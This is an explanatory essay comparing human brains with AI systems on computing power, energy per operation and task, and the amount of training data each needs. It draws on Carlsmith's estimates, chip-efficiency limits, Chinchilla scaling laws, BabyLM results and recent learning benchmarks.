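In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that thinking computers were far off because they would use too much power. He estimated that one would need more than 10 terawatts, compared with about 10 watts for a brain. If the efficiency of computers doubled every three years, closing this gap would take about 120 years.

Sandberg worked backwards from Krauss's figure of 10 terawatts to find how many operations a second Krauss had assumed. Computers at the time used about 25 nanojoules per operation on average, so 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10^20 operations a second, which is more than most published estimates for the brain. The same calculation for 10^15 operations a second gives 25 megawatts, or about 500 watts on the AI chips of 2026. Sandberg warns that assuming a number of operations and then converting it into energy "will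 give you any answer you want".

### Counting signals between neurons

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the most thorough attempt to estimate how many FLOP/s would match the brain. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy, he consulted more than 30 experts. He looked for a number that would be enough to do anything the brain does, given the right software, though not necessarily the smallest such number.

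His main method counts the signals that pass between neurons. A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels to its synapses, the junctions where it meets other neurons. Each spike raises or lowers the voltage of the neuron on the other side, which fires in turn if its voltage gets high enough. Multiplying three quantities gives the total:

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
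| Synapses in the brain | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP to reproduce the effect of one spike | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^17 |

The brain does not have enough energy for its neurons to average about 100 spikes a second, as several older estimates assumed. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that an average of only 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrodes also tend to pick up the most active cells, so recordings may overstate how often neurons typically fire.

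The number of FLOP per spike is harder to estimate. In the simplest model, a spike adds the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. Synapses don't seem to store their strengths very precisely, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be adequate. In a more detailed model, the effect of each spike rises and fades over 20 milliseconds, which takes about 40 FLOP. The upper figure of 100 FLOP covers this with a margin. Carlsmith allows similar amounts for learning and for computing when each neuron fires.

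The range is wide partly because it comes from multiplying three uncertain numbers, but mainly because nobody knows which details of the brain matter for thinking. A simulation that updated every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike had arrived, would take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to imitate a detailed model of a single cortical neuron. Running that network takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. If each of the brain's 10^11 neurons needed as much, the total would be 10^21 FLOP/s.

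Counting parts can also greatly overestimate computing power. Nvidia's V100 chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per tick and get 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, 200,000 times what it can actually do. Neurons may be similarly redundant, since about ten variables can capture most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons.

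Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower estimates more convincing. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He stresses that neuroscientists have not reached a consensus.

### Checks from machine vision and from physics

Another way to estimate the brain's computation is to take a part of the brain whose job machines can already do, and scale up. Moravec did this in 1988 with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres lead out of it. He assumed ten detections of an edge or a movement per second for each fibre, and 100 calculations per detection, which makes 10^9 calculations a second. The brain is between a thousand and a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, weight or synapses, so the whole brain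 would need 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second.

Newer neural networks that predict the spikes of retinal cells need far more computation. Scaling this up to the whole brain in the same way gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith considers this only weak evidence for a higher figure, because the networks may be much larger than the task requires.

Carlsmith also compares the brain with software that recognises objects. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do, using 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the classifier needs 10^10 FLOP/s to keep up with them. To estimate the whole brain's computation from this, Carlsmith has to guess what share of the brain does the same job and how much more computation the classifier would need to match human vision fully. His middle guesses are 0.01%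 to 0.1% of the brain and a hundred times as much computation, which imply 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. His full range of guesses implies 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith says he largely made these inputs up, and he doubts that the share of the brain is a meaningful quantity. It may be like asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" Still, the results weakly suggest that the range estimated by counting spikes is not much too low.

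Physics supplies an upper bound. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist, argued that erasing one bit of information always releases at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. (Sandberg gives 1.6 × 10^22, but he starts from too low a value for the energy of one erasure.) If every useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain performs no more than 7 × 10^21 operations a second. Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be higher, though he doesn't consider the argument airtight. The bound is 70,000 times the top of his main range, so it does little to narrow the estimate.

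### Operations per joule

A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that chips in early 2025 performed about 10^13 FLOP per joule, a fifth as much.

That figure favors the chips. Those planned for OpenAI's Abilene site in 2026 perform 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and use up to about 1,200 watts, which is 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. Halving the precision roughly doubles the speed, so they perform about 4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule with 8-bit numbers and 8 × 10^12 with 4-bit numbers. The 8-bit figure is the fairest comparison with Carlsmith's estimate.

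Even the 8-bit figure is a maximum, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and a data centre needs extra power for cooling and other equipment. If the chips average 40% of their top speed and the other equipment adds a quarter to the power, the figure falls to about 1.3 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. The table compares the brain with both this lower figure and the one from Davidson and colleagues.

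| Brain's computation | Brain's FLOP per joule | Compared with 10^13 | Compared with 1.3 × 10^12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^11 | machine 20 times as efficient | machine 2.7 times as efficient |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^13 | brain 5 times as efficient | brain about 40 times as efficient |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^15 | brain 500 times as efficient | brain about 3,700 times as efficient |

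Nobody can therefore say with confidence whether brains or machines are more efficient by this measure. The brain is more efficient on Carlsmith's central estimate, but it is thousands of times as efficient only at the very top of his range.

Memory is the main reason chips fall short of their top speed. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, list the energy each step uses. (CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all present chips.) An operation on 16-bit numbers takes about 0.15 picojoules, but fetching one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 80 picojoules, roughly the energy of 500 operations.

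AI chips save energy on memory access by using each number many times once they have fetched it. A language model that serves one user at a time uses each parameter for only one multiplication and one addition each time it fetches it, once per token. Memory access alone then uses 40 picojoules per FLOP, and efficiency drops to 2.5 × 10^10 FLOP per joule. Companies avoid most of this energy use by serving many users at once, so that each fetched parameter contributes to many answers.

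A brain stores the strength of a synapse at the synapse itself, so it doesn't have to fetch it from a separate memory. But the brain has large energy overheads of its own. According to figures from Lennie that Sandberg cites, only about 13% of the brain's energy goes into spikes, while 38% goes into maintaining the resting voltages of neurons and their supporting cells.

### The energy cost of learning

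The lifetime-learning figure of 10^24 FLOP, which Erdil and Cotra both use, assumes that the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's range of estimates for that rate gives a figure between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP. The energy is much less uncertain. At 20 watts, the brain uses 2 × 10^10 joules in a billion seconds, or 5.6 megawatt-hours, which would run an average American home for about six months.

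The largest published estimate of training compute is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4, which came out in 2025. That is 500 times the central figure for a person. The energy follows from the efficiency of the chips. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time, performs at most 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit FLOP per joule. With the same allowances as before for waiting and for other equipment, this falls to 4.5 × 10^11, so the training would have used

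5 × 10^26 / (4.5 × 10^11) ≈ 1.1 × 10^15 joules

or about 310 gigawatt-hours. A person's brain could run for 55,000 lifetimes of learning on that.

Carlsmith's uncertainty doesn't affect the 55,000-fold energy gap, because we can measure the brain's power without knowing its FLOP/s, but it does affect how much of the gap we attribute to software and how much to chips. On the central estimate, Grok 4 needed 500 times as much computation as a person, and each FLOP took about 110 times as much energy as in the brain. If the brain performs only 10^13 FLOP/s, the chips were about as efficient as a brain, and nearly all the excess came from a training method that used 50,000 times as much computation. If it performs 10^17, the training used only five times as much computation as a person, and the hardware accounted for most of the rest.

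The comparison understates the machine's efficiency in some respects. Grok 4 learned about far more subjects than any one person does, and xAI can copy it without training it again. Spread over ten million users, its training energy comes to 31 kilowatt-hours per user, compared with 5,600 for a brain. Some people would also include evolution in the brain's total, since evolution produced the brain's ability to learn. That would reverse the result, but the machine's total should then include the work of the researchers who designed its training and the evolution that produced those researchers.

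### The energy cost of a finished task

Energy per finished task matters more to a user than energy per FLOP, and on some tasks machines already use far less energy than brains. In Sandberg's sorting example, the person's brain uses 72,000 joules in an hour of work, while a 100-watt computer that finishes in ten microseconds uses a thousandth of a joule.

Recognising objects is a fairer test than sorting, which brains are bad at. At ten images a second, the whole brain uses two joules per image. The visual cortex has very roughly 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, and the same share of the energy would be 20 to 200 millijoules. EfficientNet-B2 uses 10^9 FLOP per image, which take about one millijoule on a 2026 chip running at high utilisation. But the visual cortex does much more than name objects, such as following movement and helping a person find their way around a room. People also cope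 better than classifiers with unusual pictures.

For writing and programming, the comparison depends on how many tokens the machine needs. A language model performs about two FLOP per active parameter for every token. A model with 100 billion active parameters, running at a tenth of its chips' top 8-bit speed, uses about 0.6 joules per token, including the usual extra quarter for other equipment. A 1,000-word report of some 1,300 tokens takes around 800 joules, as much as a brain uses in 40 seconds. An agent that uses a million tokens on a programming task takes 600,000 joules, as much as a brain uses in more than eight hours.

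At this rate, the energy a brain uses in an hour could generate about 120,000 tokens. The machine uses less energy if it can do an hour's human work in fewer tokens, provided the work is as good. If it succeeds only half the time and has to start again after each failure, the limit falls to 60,000 tokens per attempt. Reasoning models can easily exceed this on hard problems, so neither brains nor machines use less energy on every task.

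Some people argue that brains are not much more efficient than computers if the comparison also includes the body and its food supply. A brain needs a body, which uses about 100 watts in total. Crops grown to feed it store around 1% of the sunlight that falls on them, whereas solar panels turn about 20% into electricity. Together these two corrections favour the machine by a factor of about 100, which more than cancels the brain's fortyfold advantage in the table. They are reasonable for estimating how much land or sunlight it takes to get work done, but irrelevant to how efficient a computing device can be, because the brain's 20 watts do not include the rest of the body or food production.

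The low price of electricity is a better reason not to worry about the gap. A machine that used 10,000 times as much power as a brain would draw 200 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the American industrial price that Ho and colleagues use, it would cost $20 an hour to run, which is less than many companies pay an employee for an hour's work. The gap would therefore have to be much larger than 10,000-fold for energy alone to make machine intelligence impractical, as Krauss's argument requires.

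### How much more efficient chips can become

Landauer's limit applies to chips as well as brains. Near room temperature, it allows about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. Davidson and colleagues convert this into FLOP by observing that an operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns only one, so it loses 8 bits, plus a few more in the intermediate steps. They round this to 10 erasures per FLOP, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. That is about six and a half orders of magnitude above their figure for early 2025, and nearly six above the efficiency of a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s.

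Present chip technology will fall well short of that limit. Ho and colleagues estimate its ceiling by adding the two main costs of an operation:

E = (Q × N) + (C × L × N × V²)

The first part is the energy used to switch transistors. Q is the energy lost per switch, which must be well above Landauer's minimum for the chip to work reliably, and N is the number of switches per operation. The second part is the energy used to charge the wires between the transistors. C is a wire's electrical capacitance per metre, L is the average length of a wire and V is the voltage. Ho and colleagues assume that each switch charges one wire, so N appears in both parts.

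The estimate uses a range for each quantity. For instance, N runs from 30, for a bare circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers, to 3,000, for a chip with all its control circuits. With the middle value of every range, switching and wiring each use about 5 × 10^−17 joules. Better transistors alone would therefore at most double the efficiency, because the wires would still use as much energy as before.

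Ho and colleagues draw values at random from all the ranges and get a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit FLOP per joule for the efficiency ceiling. The circuitry needed to multiply two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so a 16-bit operation uses about 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The ceiling for 16-bit operations is then 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, about 207 times what an H100 achieves. This estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five either way, so the possible improvement over the H100 could be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

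The energy efficiency of AI chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. A 207-fold improvement is 7.7 doublings, which would take

7.7 × 2.7 ≈ 21 years

from the H100's release in 2022, or until about 2043. A 40-fold improvement would last until about 2037, and a 1,000-fold one until about 2049. The Abilene chips have used up a factor of 1.5 so far. The switch from 16-bit to 8-bit and 4-bit numbers has brought faster gains than this, but developers can't keep halving the precision for long.

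If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, chips improving at the same rate would match its operations per joule in about ten years, well before they reach their ceiling. If it performs 10^17 FLOP/s, its efficiency is about four times the central estimate of the ceiling for 8-bit operations, and present technology might never match it. At this pace, chips would take about 60 years to reach Landauer's limit, whereas the essay *Brain Efficiency* allowed two decades for a similar improvement.

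AI could keep improving after these dates, because developers can also buy more chips, as long as they can power them, or write better software. A limit on efficiency would matter mainly because it would stop the price of computation from falling. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, while five years of electricity for it cost about $3,000. If chips became much cheaper but no more efficient, electricity would become the larger expense and set a minimum price for each FLOP.

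Other kinds of hardware could exceed the ceiling. Ho and colleagues leave out chips that compute inside their own memory, somewhat as the brain does, and chips that use light or analogue signals. They also leave out reversible computing, the only one of these that could get past Landauer's limit. An ordinary AND gate turns two bits into one, and a result of 0 could have come from any of three inputs. The chip must give off heat when it loses that information. A reversible gate keeps enough information to run the step backwards, so it erases nothing and can in principle recover most of the energy it uses.

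Cooling a chip reduces the heat lost per erasure, but it does not get around the limit, because pumping that heat out to a warm room takes at least as much energy as the cooling saves. Reversible circuits have to switch slowly to recover their energy, they need a substantially different design, and correcting their errors still erases bits. As long as a chip costs ten times as much as the electricity it uses, running it at half speed to save energy would cost more than it saves. Reversible computing is therefore unlikely to attract much investment until hardware becomes far cheaper or ordinary chips get close to their ceiling.

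## How brains and machines compare in the data they need

Brains have a larger advantage over machines in how little data they need than in how little energy they use. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 18 years of 16-hour days, this comes to 210 million words, close to his figure of 200 million tokens by adulthood. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens learns from 100,000 times as much text, and one trained on 200 trillion learns from a million times as much.

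Patel's figure for people may be too high. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. But an error of a factor of two or three hardly matters when the gap is this large.

Patel makes a similar comparison for driving. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. Patel thinks Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times as much data, even if the teenager's 16 years of moving around in the world also count as practice. His estimate fits Tesla better than Waymo. Sixteen years of waking life is about 93,000 hours. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving system, which at 30 miles an hour is 330 million hours, or 3,600 times as much. Waymo's cars have driven roughly 200 million miles without a driver, which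 at the same speed is only about 70 times the teenager's waking hours, although Waymo also trains its system on billions of simulated miles.

### Would a larger model need less data?

Larger models learn more from each token. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, while Patel guesses that leading models have around 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse does roughly the job of a parameter, people might need less data simply because their brains are bigger.

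A scaling law makes it possible to estimate how much size could help. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because what people write is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from limited parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. Researchers call this the Chinchilla law, after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test it. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as an earlier model, Gopher, and trained on more than four times as much text with the same amount of computation. It did better than Gopher on a wide range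 of tests.

Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. On a fixed budget, a developer who makes the model 1% larger must therefore use about 1% less data. The size term then falls by a × 1%, and the data term rises by b × 1%. At the best possible split between size and data, these changes cancel out:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size term is therefore b/a times as large as the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term at all, so it could reach the same loss with a smaller amount of data, D′, whose term equals the two old ones combined:

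B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

Solving for the ratio of the two amounts of data gives

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, so making a model infinitely large would reduce the data it needs by a factor of about 8.5 (Patel rounds this to 10). That would shrink a 100,000-fold gap only to about 12,000-fold.

Other estimates of the constants give similar results. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the original data from a published chart and found that Hoffmann and colleagues' software had stopped before reaching the best fit. Their corrected exponents are a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to a different collection of text and got 0.353 for both. The table shows how much less data a larger model would need. A 20-fold increase in size represents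 the difference between 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion synapses.

| Starting model | Constants from | 20 times as large | Infinitely large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best split of size and data | Hoffmann and colleagues | 4.5 times less data | 8.5 times less |
| Best split of size and data | Besiroglu and colleagues | 4.1 times less data | 7.1 times less |
| Best split of size and data | *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 4.2 times less data | 7.1 times less |
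| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | Besiroglu and colleagues | about 60 times less data | about 170 times less |

The last row describes a small model trained on far more text than the formula recommends. Companies often do this because small models are cheap to run. Such a model has too few parameters for its data, so adding more would reduce the data it needs by much more than in the other rows. Even so, an infinitely large model would need 90 billion tokens to match it, which is 450 times a person's 200 million. Leading models are probably closer to the other rows. If they have 5 trillion parameters, as Patel guesses, training on 100 trillion tokens would mean 20 tokens per parameter, the same ratio as for Chinchilla.

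Network size may explain more of the gap in driving, because the network has to run on a computer inside the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each. The brain has about 3,000 times as many synapses.

### What the formula leaves out

Infinite size is far outside the range that anyone has tested. Hoffmann and colleagues' models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to small training runs and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times as much compute. The predictions got worse as the difference in compute grew.

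More importantly, the constants describe one kind of network, trained in one way. A new architecture or learning rule would have its own constants and might not follow the same formula. Patel's calculation is good evidence that enlarging present models won't close the gap, but it doesn't show how much data a better design would need. Patel himself concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether".

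*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) tested how much models could gain from better training methods when data is limited but computation is not. The models were trained on 200 million tokens of web text, which is Patel's figure for a person. With the usual methods, going through the text too many times made the models worse, because they began to memorise it. Larger models had the same problem, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. With this little data, the usual methods don't deliver the gains from size that the Chinchilla formula predicts.

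The remedy was a penalty on large parameter values, up to 30 times the standard strength, which discourages memorisation. Loss then fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions worked better still. Three models of 300 million parameters each beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Kim and colleagues calculate that the usual methods would need 5.17 times as much data to match the best combination of these techniques.

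That is a large gain from fairly simple changes, but it is small compared with the gap. Multiplying it by the factor of 8.5 from infinite size gives 44, which overstates the combined gain because Kim and colleagues' figure already allows for unlimited size. Even a 44-fold gain would still leave a 100,000-fold gap at more than 2,000-fold.

Some methods may extract more from the same text. In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model learns to write one document from another on a related subject, then generates new training text from the original collection. In their tests, this gave up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much original text would have brought. But the method took considerable extra computation, and the original collection already contained far more text than a person reads.

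### Experience that the token count leaves out

Some AI researchers think most of the remaining gap comes from an unfair comparison. An untrained network starts with random parameters, whereas a teenager brings years of experience to a first driving lesson. On this view, people learn new tasks quickly because they are well prepared, and an equally well-prepared machine would too.

An experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018) shows how much prior knowledge can matter. The researchers altered a simple platform game to remove clues that people normally rely on, for example by replacing recognisable objects with plain blocks and adding textures that hid which surfaces a player could stand on. People finished the original game in under two minutes. With the main clues about objects all hidden, they took more than 20 minutes, and many resorted to memorising moves. Hiding those clues left a learning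 program largely unaffected, because it had never relied on what the objects meant.

If preparation explains the gap, it must come from evolution, childhood or both. Patel argues that evolution can't have supplied the equivalent of a trained model, because the human genome is only 3 gigabytes, of which 1% to 2% codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. The genome is in fact smaller than he says, at about 750 megabytes, since each of its 3 billion letters is one of four possibilities and so carries two bits. Five trillion parameters at one byte each would take up almost 7,000 times as much space.

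The genome therefore can't contain the strengths of the brain's synapses, and people must learn most of what those synapses store. But this limits only how much information people inherit, and a small amount of the right information can greatly reduce the experience they need to learn. Genes could specify how neurons change during learning, or what a baby finds rewarding or surprising. Patel mentions a suggestion by Adam Marblestone, a guest on his podcast, that the most important thing to evolve was what the brain tries to optimise.

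*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) gives an example of useful preparation from a very compact source. Its researchers first trained a model on grids of cells that change according to simple, randomly chosen rules, then on ordinary text, mathematics or code. About 160 million tokens of these patterns, which contained no human data, made later training 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. The patterns helped more than ordinary web text used in the same way, even when the model was given ten times as much of the text. The gain is tiny compared with the human advantage, but the rules that generate such patterns would fit easily into a genome.

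Most of the information a child receives isn't language. The retina sends the brain roughly 10 million bits a second. Over 12 years of waking life, with a small allowance for what the second eye adds, the total is about 2.4 × 10^15 bits. A training set of 40 trillion tokens, at around four bits of information each, contains 1.6 × 10^14 bits. By this count, a child receives 15 times as much data as a large language model.

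Patel counts sensory experience differently and gets only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. The two counts differ by a factor of thousands because nobody knows how much of the eye's signal is useful for learning. Most of what a child sees is almost the same as a moment earlier.

Blind people provide a better test than either count. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual. If the amount of data mattered most, people blind from birth would learn much less than sighted people. He and Patel say that blind and deafblind people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens. Neither cites studies, and people who can't see or hear still learn from touch, movement and other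 people. But these examples are hard to reconcile with the idea that people need all that sensory data to become intelligent.

Byrnes also accepts that a teenager's life experience should count, but denies that it closes the gap. He asks whether any existing general learning algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He thinks Waymo or Tesla would have used such an algorithm if it existed, because it would have been much easier than what they did. The companies may have avoided this approach partly because the resulting network would be too big for a car's computer, but they could at least have demonstrated such a system in a data centre.

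### What built-in knowledge and planning can do

Games are useful for testing these explanations because researchers can count every action that a person or a program takes. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) compared 300 people with several programs on 90 simple video games. It measured learning efficiency by how many levels each player completed and in how few steps.

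A standard neural network method called DDQN was less than a hundredth as efficient as people on 67 of the games, and less than a ten-thousandth as efficient on 22. In one game, people completed every level within 500 steps, while DDQN took 100,000 steps to complete four levels and had not completed the fifth after a million.

The researchers' own program, EMPA, starts with some general ideas that even infants seem to have: that the world consists of objects of different kinds, that some of them pursue goals, and that things happen when objects touch. It then looks for the set of rules that best explains what it has seen, tries interactions it hasn't seen, and plans by simulating what would happen next. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and higher than theirs on about two-thirds.

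EMPA needed so little experience because its language limits the number of possible games. For games with ten kinds of object, the language can describe about 3.6 × 10^37 sets of rules. Identifying one set takes only about 125 bits of information, because 2^125 is roughly 4 × 10^37, and a few hundred well-chosen actions can easily provide that much. A neural network that starts with random parameters has to find the same rules among vastly more possibilities.

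This is the strongest evidence that preparation can account for a gap of a thousandfold or more. But EMPA had unusually good preparation. Tsividis and colleagues gave it a list of objects and their positions, which people had to work out from the screen. EMPA also described the games in the language their designers had used to write them. No one knows how to supply an equally suitable language for driving or scientific research, and inventing one would be at least as hard as finding a better way of learning.

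Some programs learn efficiently with much less built-in knowledge. EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, learns to predict how different actions will affect a game. It uses these predictions to search for good moves, and re-analyzes old experience as the predictions improve. A standard test allows a program only about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the human score, EfficientZero V2 had a median score of 1.29 and a mean of 2.43.

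The average combines very different results across games. EfficientZero V2 beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games, mostly games that give frequent rewards and require quick reactions. In Private Eye, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring, it got about 100 points, compared with a human score of nearly 70,000. People know that a detective should look for clues, and EfficientZero V2 lacks this sort of knowledge.

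Learning a model of the world and practising inside it also works in more complicated games. In 2025 Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained a system called Dreamer 4 on 2,500 hours of recorded Minecraft play. It learned to find diamonds, a task that takes thousands of steps, without playing the real game. Earlier systems had used 100 times as much data and done worse.

Developers don't train language models this way on a large scale. Their reinforcement learning usually relies on real attempts. This suits programming and mathematics, where attempts are quick and easy to repeat, but not work that takes weeks or can't be repeated. Planning inside a learned model might greatly reduce the real experience needed for such work, though it would take more computation for each real attempt. Researchers have so far shown this reduction only in games and similarly narrow settings.

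### Language models on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, a series of contests held since 2023, tests how much a language model can learn from roughly the number of words a child hears. Researchers compete to train the best model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. In the first contest, whose results Warstadt and colleagues report, the organisers scored models on grammar and on language tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They also tested whether models relied on sentence structure or on surface features such as word order.

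The winner, ELC-BERT, scored 0.74 overall. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and about 20,000 times as much training text, scored 0.71. ELC-BERT was only about three percentage points below people on the main grammar test. The model trained on 10 million words also did fairly well, scoring 0.66.

ELC-BERT's lead over Llama 2 came almost entirely from the test of structure against surface features, where it scored 0.47 and Llama 2 scored 0.26. Llama 2 led on the language tasks, 0.84 to 0.78, although ELC-BERT had extra training for those tasks and Llama 2 was only given examples in its prompt. Without such training, the organisers' small comparison models did no better than chance. ELC-BERT also processed its training text more than 450 times, for a total of about 45 billion words.

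Researchers disagree about whether repetition should count as extra data. The organisers argued at first that people also go back over their memories. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, object that this assumes a good deal about how children learn and that the organisers did not justify it. Byrnes makes the related point that people hardly pay attention to anything new while they relive a memory or play chess in their heads, so mental practice replaces experience instead of adding to it. Since the third contest, in 2025, the rules have allowed only about ten passes through the text.

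Warstadt and colleagues expected models to reach human level on these tests within a few years. Bazin and colleagues find that models trained on realistic amounts and kinds of text generally still fall short of people in grammar. The tests may also be too easy. Most of them give the model two sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and check whether it assigns a higher probability to the correct one. People can recognise a mistake without seeing the correct version beside it.

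The contests have also tested two popular explanations of why children learn so quickly. One is that they begin with simple language and move on to harder sentences. Many entrants ordered the training text this way, but saw no consistent improvement. The other is that children connect words with what they see and get responses from other people. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that none of the entries that learned from images beat the organisers' own models, and none that learned from a larger "teacher" model beat the best text-only ones. This shows that present networks can't benefit much from such help at this scale, but it may still matter a great deal to children.

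Grammar seems to need much less data than other abilities. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) concluded that 100 million words are too few for a model to develop reliable in-context learning, the ability to learn from the text in its prompt. They cite Olsson and colleagues, who found that the circuits needed for this appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. That is at least 12 times as much language as a person encounters by adulthood.

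The size of the gap therefore depends on what a model has to learn. It is fairly small for grammar, if repeated passes over the same text aren't counted. A leading model uses much of the rest of its training text to learn far more facts, languages and subjects than any person knows. But people also learn to reason and take up new occupations with their 200 million tokens, and no model trained on so little text can do anything similar.

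### Learning a new task after training

Patel argues that a trained model needs more examples and practice than an educated adult to learn a new skill, so its trillions of training tokens can't only be making up for its lack of evolution and childhood. AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each skill, including ones as ordinary as formatting a document, whereas a person who can already program can learn another programming language without that much teaching. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook exercise once or twice.

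Trained models can also learn from the text they are given, without any change to their parameters. A leading model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its instructions once, or adopt a new notation from a single example. This kind of learning is about as quick as a person's, but unlike a person, the model keeps nothing once the text is no longer in its input, unless it has written notes.

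Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* uses a little-known board game to measure this kind of learning. A model plays the opening part of the game ten times and may take notes. Each playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. The model's score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it achieves in the better of its last two games. In Epoch AI's early experiments, practice made almost no difference. GPT-6 Astra now does better on average than the median person in a small group that Epoch AI paid to play under similar conditions.

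A model could score highly because it already played well, so Epoch AI also compares models given ten games with models given only two. In one version of this experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten games than with two, and other leading models achieved two or three more. These gains are clear evidence of learning from experience, which earlier models had not shown.

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures how quickly a system learns the rules of something new. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the aim by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, who can solve all the games. In March 2026 the best of the leading models scored about 0.5%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which connects every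 company's models to the games in the same way. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

This does show better learning, in that Astra can work out unfamiliar rules from far fewer attempts than earlier models could. The difference between its two scores also suggests that many of its remaining failures came from losing track of what had already happened. But ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure how much data went into training, and OpenAI may have trained Astra on many similar games. EMPA needed few actions because its designers had given it suitable ideas about games, and Astra may have learned such ideas through an enormous amount of practice. Patel doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years, and a model could make this much progress on ARC-AGI-3 even if he is right.

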